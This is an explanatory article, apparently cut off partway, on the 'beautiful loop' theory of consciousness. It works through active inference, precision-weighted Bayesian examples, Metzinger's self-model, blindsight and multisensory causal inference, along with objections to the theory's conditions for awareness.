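# The beautiful loop theory: reality model, Bayesian binding and epistemic depth as conditions for awareness

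## What does the beautiful loop theory claim, and what background does it need?

The beautiful loop theory is a scientific theory of consciousness that tries to explain which kinds of system are aware, and why. It uses active inference, the view that a system perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. Ruben Laukkonen, a cognitive scientist who studies meditation and insight, developed the theory with Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the main architect of active inference, and Chandaria is a researcher at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) ask whether active inference can model consciousness, and offer three conditions which, they argue, imply that it can. The article came out in *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews*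 in September 2025, after they had posted several preprint versions from March onwards.

The beautiful loop theory has three conditions for awareness. First, a system needs a reality model, a single coherent model of world, body and self that determines what the system can know or act upon. Second, candidate interpretations must compete to enter that model through Bayesian binding, which admits only those that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long run. Third, the system needs epistemic depth, which means that the reality model feeds back through the whole system (the loop of the title), so that the system models its own knowing.

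This account is based on the article's abstract and the authors' later descriptions of the theory. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which uses the theory as a test case, presents all three conditions as necessary, so a system lacking any one of them would not be aware. Whether the three together are sufficient is a separate and harder question.

### How active inference works

A brain has to work out what caused the signals it gets from the eyes, ears, skin and gut, because it has no direct view of the world. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview about the theory, Laukkonen describes these signals as noisy and badly disconnected, since sight, sound and visceral sensation each come in at a different place. According to active inference, the brain makes the problem tractable by predicting its own input and then dealing only with the errors. Laukkonen adds that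 the resulting picture of the world need not be accurate, as long as it is good enough to keep the creature alive.

Predicting the input takes a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce sensory data. Write s for the hidden state of the world and o for the observation. The model is then a joint probability with two factors:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) × p(s)

The factor p(s) is the prior, the belief about the state before the data arrive. The factor p(o | s) is the likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation if the world were in state s. Perception runs the model backwards, from observation to cause, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

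p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) ÷ p(o)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief that results from updating a prior with data. The divisor p(o) is the probability of the observation averaged over all the states the model allows.

Prediction error is the difference between the signal that arrives and the signal the model predicted, o − g(s), where o is the arriving signal and g(s) is the prediction from state s. Precision is the reliability assigned to a signal or belief, formally the inverse of its variance, 1/σ². It determines how much each error changes the belief. If a system gave every error the same weight, it would revise its beliefs in response to noise.

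A small example shows how. (It is an illustration, and the numbers are not the authors'.) A woman walks into a room that she expects to be at 20 degrees. Her expectation is loose, with a variance of 4, so its precision is 0.25. The thermometer on the wall shows 26, and it is a decent thermometer, with a variance of 1 and therefore a precision of 1. The prediction error is 6 degrees. If both the expectation and the thermometer's noise follow a bell curve, the posterior is simply an average in which each value counts in proportion to its precision:

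(0.25 × 20 + 1 × 26) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 31 ÷ 1.25 = 24.8

Her belief travels four-fifths of the way to the reading. The precisions also add up, to 1.25, so she ends more certain than either source alone would have made her. Now swap in a cheap thermometer whose precision is only 0.25:

(0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 26) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 11.5 ÷ 0.5 = 23

The reading is still 26 and the error is still 6 degrees. Only the trust in the reading has changed, and the belief is 1.8 degrees lower as a result. This matters because the most technical proposal in the beautiful loop theory concerns a mechanism that sets precision, which helps shape every belief the system forms.

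Nobody supposes that neurons do long division. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, show how a simple circuit could reach the same answer by settling. Their circuit has three neuron-like nodes. One holds the current belief, one holds the error against the senses, and one holds the error against the prior. In the simplest case, where the model predicts that the thermometer will show the true temperature, the belief moves as follows:

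rate of change of belief = sensory precision × (observation − belief) + prior precision × (prior − belief)

The belief starts at 20, where the good thermometer pulls it upwards with a strength of 6 and the prior does not pull at all, so it rises. At 23 the pulls are 3 upwards and 0.75 downwards, so it keeps rising. At 24.8 the pulls are 1.2 in each direction, and the belief settles there, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives, although nothing in the circuit resembles the rule.

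What the circuit reduces as it settles is variational free energy, usually just "free energy". Let q(s) be the system's working estimate of the posterior, and let E mean an average over that estimate. Then

F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

which is not very illuminating as it stands. Whyte and colleagues give two ways of rewriting it that are. Both use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is never below zero:

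F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

In the upper line, free energy is the gap between the estimate and the true posterior, plus the "surprise" of the observation, meaning how improbable it was under the model. Since the gap cannot be negative, free energy can never fall below surprise, and the two are equal exactly when the estimate matches the true posterior. The system cannot compute this version because it has no access to the true posterior, but it can compute everything in the lower line. The KL term there is complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the other term is accuracy, which measures how well the belief accounts for the data. A good estimate explains the observation without moving too far from the prior. A system that maximized accuracy alone would fit the noise in its data and need constant revision.

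In the room with the good thermometer, free energy is half the sum of the precision-weighted squared errors, ignoring constants. It is 18 if the woman keeps her estimate at 20 degrees, 4.5 if she fully accepts the thermometer's reading, and 3.6, its minimum, if she estimates 24.8 degrees.

On this view, real brains perform many such updates in stacked layers. Each layer's belief serves as an observation for the layer above and as a prior for the layer below, so predictions travel down and errors travel up. The woman's prior of 20 degrees may have come from a broader belief that the heating was off. If errors keep arriving from below, the layer that holds this broader belief may switch to "the heating is on" and send down a prior of 25 instead. The same reading of 26 from the good thermometer then yields 25.8. The layers need not form a strict sequence, since messages in the cortex also pass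 directly between distant levels.

That last point comes from Hohwy and Seth's *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates* (2020), which also gives the reason precision needs estimating in its own right. Signals that were reliable yesterday may not be today, so a competent system needs expectations about its own expectations, including how much to trust them and how fast to revise them. Hohwy and Seth identify this adjustment of trust with attention. In this framework, attending to something means increasing the precision of its errors.

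So far the system has only revised its predictions to fit the world. It can also change the world to fit its predictions, which is the "active" part of active inference. The woman can keep her prediction of 20 degrees and open a window until the thermometer reads 20, which also removes the prediction error. Hohwy and Seth describe bodily movement in the same way: the brain predicts where the arm will be, and reflexes move the arm until its felt position matches the prediction.

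Planning needs one further quantity, because future observations have not happened yet and the system can only estimate them. Whyte and colleagues call it expected free energy, and it breaks down like this:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the distance between the outcomes a plan would probably bring and the outcomes the system prefers. Ambiguity measures how poorly those outcomes would reveal the state of the world; switching on the light in a dark room lowers it. Novelty is the amount the system would learn about its own model, and it has a minus sign in G because learning is desirable. An agent that minimises G therefore seeks both its preferred outcomes and information. In the beautiful loop theory, winning inferences reduce *long-term* uncertainty, and this forward-looking part of the framework is the natural place to look for a formal meaning of that claim.

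### What awareness means

A system is aware, in this theory's sense, when there is something it is like for the system to be in a state, whether or not it has thoughts about itself. Philosophers usually call this "phenomenal consciousness", and the phrase "what it is like" goes back to Thomas Nagel. Tasting coffee and having a headache are examples, while digesting the coffee, as far as anyone knows, is not.

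People use the word "conscious" for several other things, and it is easy to explain one of them and claim to have explained another. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish two of these in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long report on assessing consciousness in AI systems that Laukkonen and Seth co-wrote. One is access consciousness. A piece of information is access-conscious if the system can reason with it, report it and use it to guide action. They write that AI systems may already have some access consciousness, since such systems can report on some of their internal states and seem to have some control over them. This leaves open whether those states feel like anything.

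Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the subject of experience. It requires a system to model itself as an object distinct from the rest of the world. Chandaria and colleagues allow that there may be a basic, unreflective kind that is felt. But a system could also represent itself, and know that it does so, without this settling whether it feels like anything. It also seems that experience can continue at full strength without thoughts about oneself. Laukkonen, a former competitive kickboxer, says that sparring is still his quickest route to concentration, and that his mind seems to disappear while he does it.

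Being awake is also different from being aware. Whyte and colleagues divide the science of consciousness into the study of contents (what someone is aware of), global states (such as sleep, ordinary waking and the vegetative state) and the self. Clinicians often assess global states from behaviour. A dreamer is aware while asleep, and a patient in a vegetative state may open her eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking while her doctors find no sign that she experiences anything. So explaining what keeps an animal awake would not be enough to explain awareness.

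Statements of the theory differ on what it is meant to explain. Laukkonen introduces epistemic depth by asking why people have a sense of knowing their reality model, the "qualia" of "I know that I know". This sounds like more than raw feeling. A mouse in pain presumably feels something, but it is much less obvious that the mouse knows that it knows. Laukkonen and colleagues say this knowing is distinct from self-consciousness. They describe it as non-local, a property of the reality model as a whole, so the mouse would need no concept of being a mouse. They call the reality model's continual confirmation that it exists and knows "field-evidencing". Still, there is a step from "the system models its own knowing" to "there is something it is like to be the system". Someone who rejects that step could accept every mechanism in the theory and conclude that it explains only a sophisticated kind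 of access.

### The challenge from Hohwy and Seth

The beautiful loop theory builds on active inference, a framework that was already years old. Two supporters of the framework had warned against mistaking it for a theory of consciousness. Hohwy and Seth prefer to call the framework "predictive processing", and Laukkonen treats the two names as interchangeable.

Hohwy and Seth were frustrated with the search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain activity sufficient for a conscious state or content. Decades of scanning had produced plenty of correlations. But knowing that a region is active when a volunteer consciously sees a striped patch isn't enough to predict when else it will be active, or to explain why the experience has the character it has. Hohwy and Seth follow the philosopher David Chalmers in calling such correlates arbitrary. They wanted systematic ones,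 and they argued that researchers could find them by interpreting brain activity through a general account of what brains do. Predictive processing is such an account, and researchers can match its terms, such as precision, hierarchy and top-down prediction, to features of experience. A large part of its appeal, in their view, is that it doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

The same generality prevents it from being a theory of consciousness. In its broadest form, the free energy principle, it covers anything that keeps itself in a steady state far from equilibrium. That includes viruses, so minimising free energy cannot be what makes a creature aware. In the room example, a chip costing a few pence could store 20, 26 and the two precisions and calculate 24.8, and nobody would think it felt anything.

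In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees the pictures alternate rather than blend. In 2008, Hohwy and others proposed that the conscious picture is the one belonging to the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. This proposal has led to quantitative predictions and brain-imaging work. Hohwy and Seth still regard it as a good starting point, but they don't claim that it gives a sufficient condition for consciousness. They also repeat the philosopher John Searle's objection that the volunteer was already conscious on entering the scanner. The experiment can show what selects one picture over the other in someone who is already aware, but not why that person is aware at all.

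A year later, Seth and Hohwy (2021) argued in *Predictive processing as an empirical theory for consciousness science* that the field needs theories *for* consciousness science, perhaps more than it needs theories *of* consciousness. Laukkonen quotes this slogan. Seth and Hohwy objected that theories of consciousness tend to identify it with a single process, which makes it hard to explain the variety of properties that experiences have. They preferred to map mechanisms to those properties one by one.

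Laukkonen and his co-authors accept the claim that active inference, as it was in 2020, lacked whatever distinguishes conscious systems, and the beautiful loop theory is their attempt to supply it. They plainly did not take the accompanying strategic advice, that a general theory of consciousness may be the wrong goal for now. However, because their theory has three separate conditions, it is less exposed to the charge of identifying consciousness with one thing.

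Hohwy and Seth thought it likely that some aspects of the framework would eventually grow into an explanation of consciousness, provided someone could separate the aspects that apply particularly to conscious creatures from those that apply to everything. They suggested that conscious creatures might have explicit models where simpler ones have only implicit ones, or might be able to model what would happen if they acted otherwise, or might have models that reach far into the future. According to Closer To Truth's *Friston’s Free-Energy Principle and Active Inference*, Friston similarly held that a mind arises when self-evidencing, the process by which a system gathers evidence for its own model, acquires "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth". In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) proposed, as a speculative hypothesis, that adding constraints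 on generative models might make it possible to say which systems are conscious.

The beautiful loop theory fits that description fairly well, because its three conditions are constraints on generative models. The cheap thermometer chip meets none of them. It has no unified model of world, body and self, nothing in it competes to enter such a model, and it doesn't model its own estimating. The theory therefore excludes the chip, as it should, but this is an easy test. Hohwy and Seth describe a much harder one for any theory that hopes to solve the "hard problem", the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all. Such a theory would have to leave no open question whether a system that fits its description is conscious. It is not obvious that any list of computational conditions could do this, and the question remains open for anyone who can imagine a system that meets all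 three conditions without being conscious.

Other researchers have also tried to explain consciousness using active inference. *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness* argues that such proposals need refining before they amount to a process theory, and recommends working computational models as one way to refine them. Whyte and colleagues, including Friston, Seth and Hohwy, took a cautious approach. They collected models of well-studied laboratory phenomena such as rivalry, identified the assumptions the models share, and treated those assumptions as a minimal theory. They deliberately avoided speculating about the wider functions of consciousness. Laukkonen objects to this kind of restraint. He thinks a theory has to account for the full breadth of consciousness, including deep meditation, and that researchers who focus on one narrow problem end up with toy models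 that can't be true. Friston co-authored both theories. The beautiful loop theory claims much more than the minimal theory, which stays close to existing experiments, so the beautiful loop theory needs more evidence.

### How the theory arose

Laukkonen says that he and Chandaria spent nearly a month together, working full time on the paper that presents the theory. Both are meditators, and both had been thinking about consciousness scientifically for decades. They started from their firmest beliefs, drawn from research and contemplative practice, and treated these as axioms. Laukkonen defends the use of introspection, arguing that a meditator who works on consciousness will draw on that experience anyway and that it is more honest to say so.

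After about four weeks, the model failed. He remembers the moment as "Oh, crap, I don't think we're right about this," and he thought the two of them were about to give up. Instead, they took the model apart and built the article from the pieces that still seemed useful.

It's a good story, but it isn't evidence for the theory, which has to be judged on its arguments and on any tests it survives. Laukkonen's own research is the best reason for saying so. He studies the feeling of insight, the "aha" that people use as a quick sign that an idea is true, and he reports that in half a dozen experiments he has manipulated this feeling and produced false insights. He grants that he and Chandaria relied on the same feeling as they worked, each testing his hunches against the other's.

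The name alludes to Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop*. Hofstadter's idea is roughly that a self appears when a system's symbols become rich enough to represent the system that contains them. Laukkonen and Chandaria kept the circular structure, but their loop is meant to produce a knowing that is present before any self is. In their theory, the self is one more item inside the reality model.

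The loop was also the hardest part to express in mathematics. Friston helped formulate it as hyper-modelling, an added layer of inference, or a parameter, that tracks the precision weightings at every level and how the levels relate to one another. In the thermometer example, someone had to decide whether to give the reading a precision of 1 or 0.25. A single global hyper-model would predict and set that value and the corresponding values at every other level. Laukkonen says the idea works surprisingly coherently within active inference, but that the formal work is a challenge still in progress and will take a lot of people to figure out.

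## What is the reality model, and what does it explain?

In the beautiful loop theory, the reality model is what the loop feeds back. As in the thermometer example, learned beliefs combine with sensory errors to produce posteriors, and according to Laukkonen these posteriors make up what a person experiences. He means this to cover all experience, including the objects in the room, the body in the chair, the memories that come to mind and the sense of being someone.

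The reality model is a posterior about how things are now, which the system infers using its generative model. The generative model, p(o, s), covers every situation the system can represent, including how a lion would sound in the hallway. The preprint abstract by Laukkonen and colleagues blurs this distinction by referring to "a reality or generative world model", but Chandaria and colleagues make it when they write that the brain settles on a posterior world model, which becomes our experience.

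A familiar illusion shows why the theory asks for a single model. (The example and its numbers are an illustration, not the authors' own.) A man sits in a train at a platform, and the train beside it begins to slide past his window. Suppose he knows that exactly one of the two is moving. The view fits both possibilities equally well, so his prior decides, and because his train is due to leave he gives it 0.8. He feels himself move. Then he registers that there was no jolt. A departing train would start this smoothly with probability 0.1, while a stationary one would give no jolt with probability 0.95:

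his train is moving: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

the other train is moving: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

The posterior probability that he is moving is 0.08 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.3. He stops feeling that he is moving and, in the same step, sees the other train set off.

Two separate models, one for his body and one for the scene, would assign 0.3 to "I am moving" and 0.7 to "that train is moving", but neither would represent the fact that exactly one of these is true. If the man treated them as independent, he would assign a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 to both trains moving or neither moving, which he has already ruled out. A joint posterior assigns these cases zero probability. In this sense, a unified model represents how its parts depend on one another. It doesn't explain why the man experiences one definite scene instead of a 70/30 mixture, which the second condition addresses.

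The "epistemic field" is whatever such a model makes available to be known or acted upon. The term comes from the 2025 abstract, which Closer To Truth quotes. The man can look at the other train, wonder where it is going, or wave to somebody on board. He cannot observe or act on the width of his pupils in this way, although his brain adjusts it all the time, so it is outside the field. The hum of the heating is presumably in the field even before he listens for it.

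### The self inside the model

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger developed much of this account two decades earlier. Chandaria and colleagues cite him for the idea that the world model contains a self-model. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) begins with the least a conscious system could have, which he calls the presence of a world, and sets three constraints on it.

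The first constraint, "globality", is that information is conscious only if many capacities, such as attention, thought and the control of action, can use it at the same time. Conscious information also always forms part of an integrated model of the world. The second, "presentationality", is that the system represents that world as happening now. The third, "transparency", is that the system can't recognise its model as a model, because its attention can't access the earlier stages of processing. For example, someone holding a sheet of paper experiences the paper but not the brain process that represents it.

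The first condition of the beautiful loop theory most resembles Metzinger's globality. His version also requires the world to be "known" only in a weak sense. People can see and attend to shades of colour too fine to remember or name, so he concludes that experience needs neither concepts nor language. Transparency is harder to fit into the newer theory, since Laukkonen and colleagues hold that the world model contains the knowledge that it exists. Both claims could be true if a creature knew that a world was present to it without knowing that this world was a representation.

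None of the three constraints involves a self. A system that met only these would have a world frozen in a single moment, with no point of view on it, and Metzinger admits that probably no such creature exists. Adding a self-model divides the world model, so the system can represent some things as itself, the rest as not itself, and relations between the two, such as looking at a book or reaching for a glass. Metzinger concludes that there are no selves, only organisms with self-models that they can't see as models. The beautiful loop theory requires a self-model nested within the world model, but it doesn't depend on this conclusion.

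Experience can apparently continue when the self no longer includes a body. Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, discusses out-of-body experiences in which people feel they are an extensionless point outside their physical body, and dreams in which the dreamer has no body. The dreamers still have a robust sense of self, which he takes to require only a location in space and time.

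The evidence that the whole self can disappear is weaker. Metzinger's examples are certain religious experiences and severe depersonalisation, and he acknowledges that he is inferring the most plausible explanation. A person who reports that nobody was there also remembers the episode as something that happened to her, which complicates her report. By contrast, Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014), in *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, stress that dreams are almost always first-person, and they put the self at the centre of the modelled world. However, the self could be central to the model and nearly always present, and still be only a part of it.

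### What dreams show

Dreaming is the best evidence that a reality model can run with little help from the senses. Hobson and colleagues propose that the brain is born with a virtual reality generator, which experience turns into a generative model. Sensory prediction errors correct this model in waking life but not in dreams. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brain also blocks most movement, so a dreamer's legs stay still when she dreams of running.

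The thermometer arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happens when sensory errors lose their influence. (This too is only an illustration.) Keep everything in the woman's room as it was, but let the precision of the reading fall to 0.01:

(0.25 × 20 + 0.01 × 26) ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) = 5.26 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 20.2

The world now hardly affects her belief about the temperature, yet the belief is still definite. Metzinger, following the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, calls waking life "online dreaming", a dreamlike state constrained by the senses. The wiring of the visual system gives this some support. The lateral geniculate nucleus is the main relay between the eyes and the visual cortex, and *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness* cites a figure of nearly 95% for the share of its input that doesn't come from the retina. But that is a share of inputs, and a small input can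 still have a large influence.

Dreams also raise a problem about the word "coherent". Hobson recorded a dream in which he stood in an elegant apartment and watched a series of shootings that he had arranged. He didn't know where he was, how he had got there, or who the killers and victims were, and he never suspected that he was asleep. The dream was a poor model of anything, but it was vivid, and it was a single scene with a single self in it. The first condition must cover dreamers, so "coherent" has to mean something weaker than that the contents make sense together, perhaps only that they belong to one scene at one moment.

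A woman in dreamless sleep keeps what she has learned, and will recognise her bedroom when she wakes. If she is aware of nothing while she sleeps, a stored generative model isn't enough for awareness. The model also has to be running, so the abstract's word "simulation" is important.

The first condition explains why people experience a world of objects when their senses deliver only scattered signals, and why the body appears as one of those objects. It also explains some errors. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* describes Vilayanur Ramachandran's experiments with amputees, in which a mirror reflects the healthy limb so that it appears where the missing one would be. Some patients then feel the missing limb move. This is hard to explain if people simply sense their bodies, but we would expect it if they experience a model of the body.

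But the condition doesn't explain why any of this is experienced. Metzinger suggested that the neural basis of the world model is a large, tightly interconnected cluster of activity, but granted that this doesn't explain what turns the cluster into the world an organism lives in. Chandaria and colleagues ask why only some contents of the generative model are conscious. Even Hobson and colleagues tie prediction to "conscious (and unconscious)" perception, and if prediction underlies both, it can't explain the difference between them.

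### Models that run without awareness

Some of the brain's models clearly work unconsciously, including those that guide movement. When a person reaches for a cup, visual feedback about the hand is roughly a tenth of a second out of date, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time. The motor system compensates with forward models, which use a copy of the outgoing command to predict where the limb will be and what it will feel. It then corrects the prediction as signals arrive. The usual explanation of why people can't tickle themselves is also that the brain predicts the touch and damps the sensation.

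A forward model of the body has priors, errors and posteriors, yet people are unaware of most of what it does. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale and his colleagues had volunteers point at a light and moved the light while their eyes were jumping towards it. The volunteers' hands changed course and landed near the new position, but the volunteers didn't notice that the light had moved. So the mechanism that Laukkonen uses to explain the contents of experience also runs in the same person without contributing to them.

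Blindsight is more awkward still. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people unable to see in part or all of the visual field, by their own account, while they still guess the position or movement of objects there far better than chance. Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported in 2008 on a man, known as TN, whose strokes had destroyed this area on both sides. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles and steered around them, although he reported no sight of them. (Some researchers suspect that blindsight patients have faint experiences which they hesitate to call seeing. That would weaken the case, but it wouldn't touch Goodale's.)

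TN's case is a problem for the definition of the epistemic field, which includes whatever can be known *or acted upon*. He acted on the boxes, so under a literal reading they were in his field. The theory then implies either that he was aware of them or that the field extends beyond what the reality model lets into experience.

The natural reply, which Metzinger already had available, is that only the unified model counts. *Being No One* (2004), a set of slides from a lecture at the Sorbonne, defines the phenomenal self-model as the part of the mental self-model that is "currently embedded" in the global model of the world, so a good deal of a person's self-model can be unconscious. On this view, the forward model that steers the hand is a specialized process whose results mostly stay outside the global model, and so is whatever steered TN. "Acted upon" would then have to mean that the creature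 as a whole can use a thing flexibly and for many purposes. TN could avoid the boxes, but he couldn't describe them or decide to come back later for the largest.

This reply is probably right. Since priors, errors and posteriors occur both inside and outside awareness, the difference has to come from membership of the unified model. But the first condition doesn't say how an inference becomes a member. Laukkonen's answer is that the inference must win a competition and cohere with the model already running, which is Bayesian binding. The reply therefore relies on the second condition to explain the model's unity. The second condition also relies on the first, since an inference can cohere with the current model only if there is one. This circularity need not be vicious, because the model at one moment can determine which inferences join it at the next. But it means the two conditions aren't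 independent pieces of evidence that a system is aware.

The first condition could define unity without mentioning binding if it used Metzinger's idea of globality, on which a model is unified if its contents are available to many capacities at once. This would exclude the forward model. But such availability is only access consciousness, and the theory is meant to explain felt experience. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, makes a similar point about the highest-posterior account of binocular rivalry, which he classes as an account of access that doesn't discuss the processes behind phenomenal experience.

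Whichever definition the authors choose, the unity has to belong to the system itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* gives a test that rules out any world model that exists only because someone outside reads it off the system. For example, if a weather service displayed its temperature, wind and rain records on one screen, only the forecaster would have a unified picture.

### Is the condition circular?

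Laukkonen introduces the first condition as a "generative, phenomenal, unified reality model". "Phenomenal" already names what the theory is supposed to explain. A little later, he says of the always-running model, "That is your conscious experience."

If the reality model is conscious experience by definition, then "a system needs a reality model in order to be aware" just means that it needs conscious experience in order to be aware, which is true but uninformative. The definition would also exclude forward models and blindsight from the reality model simply because they are unconscious, without explaining why they are unconscious.

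The claim that the reality model is experience could instead be an identity claim, like the claim that water is H2O. Chemists could recognise water without knowing its composition, and could establish the composition without asking whether the substance looked like water. They then found that the two coincided, and the identity went on to explain how water behaves. To support the identity here, researchers would have to pick out the reality model in a brain without first asking whether its owner is aware, and then show that the model and awareness are present and absent together. Dreams and phantom limbs offer some support, since in both cases experience follows the model when the model doesn't match the world. But dreamers and amputees are already aware, so their cases support only the weaker claim that the model determines what they experience, rather than the claim that it is their experience.

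The identity claim also needs to specify whether experience is a representation's vehicle or its content. Metzinger separates the vehicle, a process in the brain, from the content, such as a sheet of paper here and now. If Laukkonen means that experience is the process, he faces the familiar question of why this process feels like anything when others don't. If he means that experience is the content, he has to account for the many contents that brains represent unconsciously, such as the new position of Goodale's light.

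Metzinger raised this kind of objection to his own account, asking whether it was "trivially circular" because it used transparency to help define consciousness but called only conscious representations transparent. He postponed his answer until his discussion of the self.

Laukkonen used the word "phenomenal" in an interview, and it would be unfair to judge the theory by that word alone. The abstract describes the first condition without it, as a model that determines what a system can know or act upon. If "know" doesn't implicitly refer to experience, someone could check whether a system has such a model without settling whether the system is aware. This version is better because it is not circular, but under it the reality model can no longer be said to explain awareness by itself.

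It also fits better with the rest of the theory. Chandaria and colleagues, who include two of the theory's three authors, say that under this proposal awareness may be "turned on" when the system recursively shares its world model with itself. If the world model were already conscious experience, awareness would be present without that recursion.

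## How do inferences compete and bind into one model?

Suppose a woman is looking at a red ball and a blue cube. One part of her visual system responds to the colours and another to the shapes. Those responses would be the same for a blue ball and a red cube, but she sees straight away which colour goes with which shape. The binding problem is how a brain manages this. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Five coloured shapes allow 120 pairings of colour with shape, or 14,400 combinations if each shape is also moving in its own direction.

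The same problem arises between the senses. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, divide it into two questions: which signals come from the same object, and how best to combine those that do. The thermometer example involved only the second. The woman assumed that the thermometer was measuring her room. If it had been measuring the inside of the fridge, she would have been wrong to average at all.

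A reality model needs well-bound objects that share one scene with one body in it. In the beautiful loop theory, a single mechanism, Bayesian binding, both forms the objects and combines them into that scene.

### How an interpretation gets in

Laukkonen describes the process roughly as follows. At any moment the brain has several possible interpretations of what is happening. For example, a creak in the hallway could be the lodger, the heating pipes or a lion. Precision determines how much the evidence for each one counts, so a creak in a silent house counts for more than a creak during a party. The most credible interpretations go forward, but they must also fit the reality model that is already running. The lion doesn't fit, because nothing else in the model would put one in the hallway. The lodger fits if the model already has him at home, and he then becomes part of it. The model now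 predicts footsteps, and the next sounds count for or against that prediction.

Laukkonen says the inferences with the highest precision win, and he explains precision as "their expected likelihood to be true". In the usual mathematics, precision differs from likelihood of being true. It measures how narrow a belief's probability distribution is, and a narrow belief can be improbable. A worked example shows which of the two must determine the winner.

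### A flash and a sound

A woman sees a flash and hears a sound at the same moment, and has to judge whether one event caused both. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) worked out how an ideal observer would decide. The following numbers are made up to illustrate their method. Her vision has a noise variance of 1 and her hearing has one of 4. Before the signals arrive, she expects events around position 0, with a variance of 100, and considers one cause and two causes equally likely.

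Let v and a be the positions at which the flash and the sound register, and let V, A and P be the variances of vision, hearing and the prior. Leaving out a constant that both expressions share, the probability of the signals is

one cause: exp(−[(v − a)²P + v²A + a²V] ÷ 2D) ÷ √D, where D = VA + VP + AP

two causes: exp(−v² ÷ 2(V + P) − a² ÷ 2(A + P)) ÷ √((V + P)(A + P))

Since she began with even odds, the posterior probability of one cause is the first number divided by the sum of the two. With the flash at 0, the results are:

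| | Sound registers at 2 | Sound registers at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the signals, one cause | 0.0298 | 0.000073 |
| Probability of the signals, two causes | 0.0096 | 0.0072 |
| Posterior probability of one cause | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Best estimate of the sound's position | 0.77 | 7.63 |

The two-cause model allows almost any pair of positions, so it gives each pair a low probability. The one-cause model gives a higher probability to pairs that are close together. If the signals coincide exactly, the one-cause model has a posterior probability of 0.82. The two models are equally probable when the sound is just under 4 units from the other signal.

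The bottom row is a weighted average of two estimates. If the flash and the sound had one cause, the best estimate of its position is 0.40, close to the flash because vision is more reliable than hearing. If they had two causes, the best estimate for the sound alone is 1.92. Weighting these estimates by 0.76 and 0.24 gives 0.77. The flash therefore pulls the sound more than halfway towards itself, an effect ventriloquists rely on, but it barely moves a sound that registers at 8.

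The sound at 8 also shows why precision can't be used to choose between interpretations. If there was one cause, both signals bear on its position, and the estimate has a precision of 1.26. If there were two, the estimate of the sound's position has a precision of only 0.26. Yet the one-cause interpretation is almost certainly false. So the choice of interpretation has to depend on posterior probability, while precision determines how much each signal counts.

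The same arithmetic shows what "coheres with the current model" means, because the woman's conclusion from one flash and sound becomes her prior for the next. Suppose the sound registered at 2, so she now puts the probability that sights and sounds in this room come from the same events at 0.76. If another flash and sound arrive from a new place, again with a gap of 2, the probability rises to 0.91. A third pair with a gap of 8 then lowers it to 0.09, so she still separates the signals, but less confidently than at the start, when the same pair would have lowered it to 0.01.

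People behave much like this ideal observer. Körding and colleagues had 19 students watch brief flashes and listen to simultaneous bursts of noise, each at one of five positions, and press buttons to report where each had been. Their model, with four adjustable quantities, explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always merged the two signals. They also applied their model to an earlier experiment in which people said whether the flash and the sound had one cause. It explained 72% of the variance in those judgements and reproduced an odd error, in which people placed the sound too far from the flash when they judged that there were two causes. This happens because people infer two causes on the trials where sensory noise shifts the perceived sound away from the flash.

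Other researchers have since used the method widely. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* lists among its successes the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. The illusion is relevant to the beautiful loop theory because the theory's reality model contains a body. Körding and colleagues call their model a partial answer to the question of how sights and sounds join into one conscious percept.

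The model's ideal observer averages over both possibilities instead of picking a winner, and this averaging model fitted the responses better than its rivals did. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people doing a similar task. Auditory and visual areas represented the positions as if the signals had separate sources, a region further up the hierarchy represented them as if there were a single source, and only a region above that combined the signals as causal inference requires. One brain can therefore hold the competing estimates at the same time, and perhaps only their average enters the reality model. If so, "competition" describes the process only loosely, at least when the candidates are positions that can be averaged.

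### Binocular rivalry

In binocular rivalry, one eye is shown a picture of, say, a face and the other a house. The two can't be averaged into anything sensible, and the viewer sees one or the other. Because the experience changes while the pictures stay the same, rivalry is the standard laboratory case of competition. Hohwy, Roepstorff and Friston (2008) separate two problems in *Predictive coding explains binocular rivalry*. The selection problem is why the viewer sees, for example, the face instead of the house or a blend. The alternation problem is why the viewer's perception then switches to the house.

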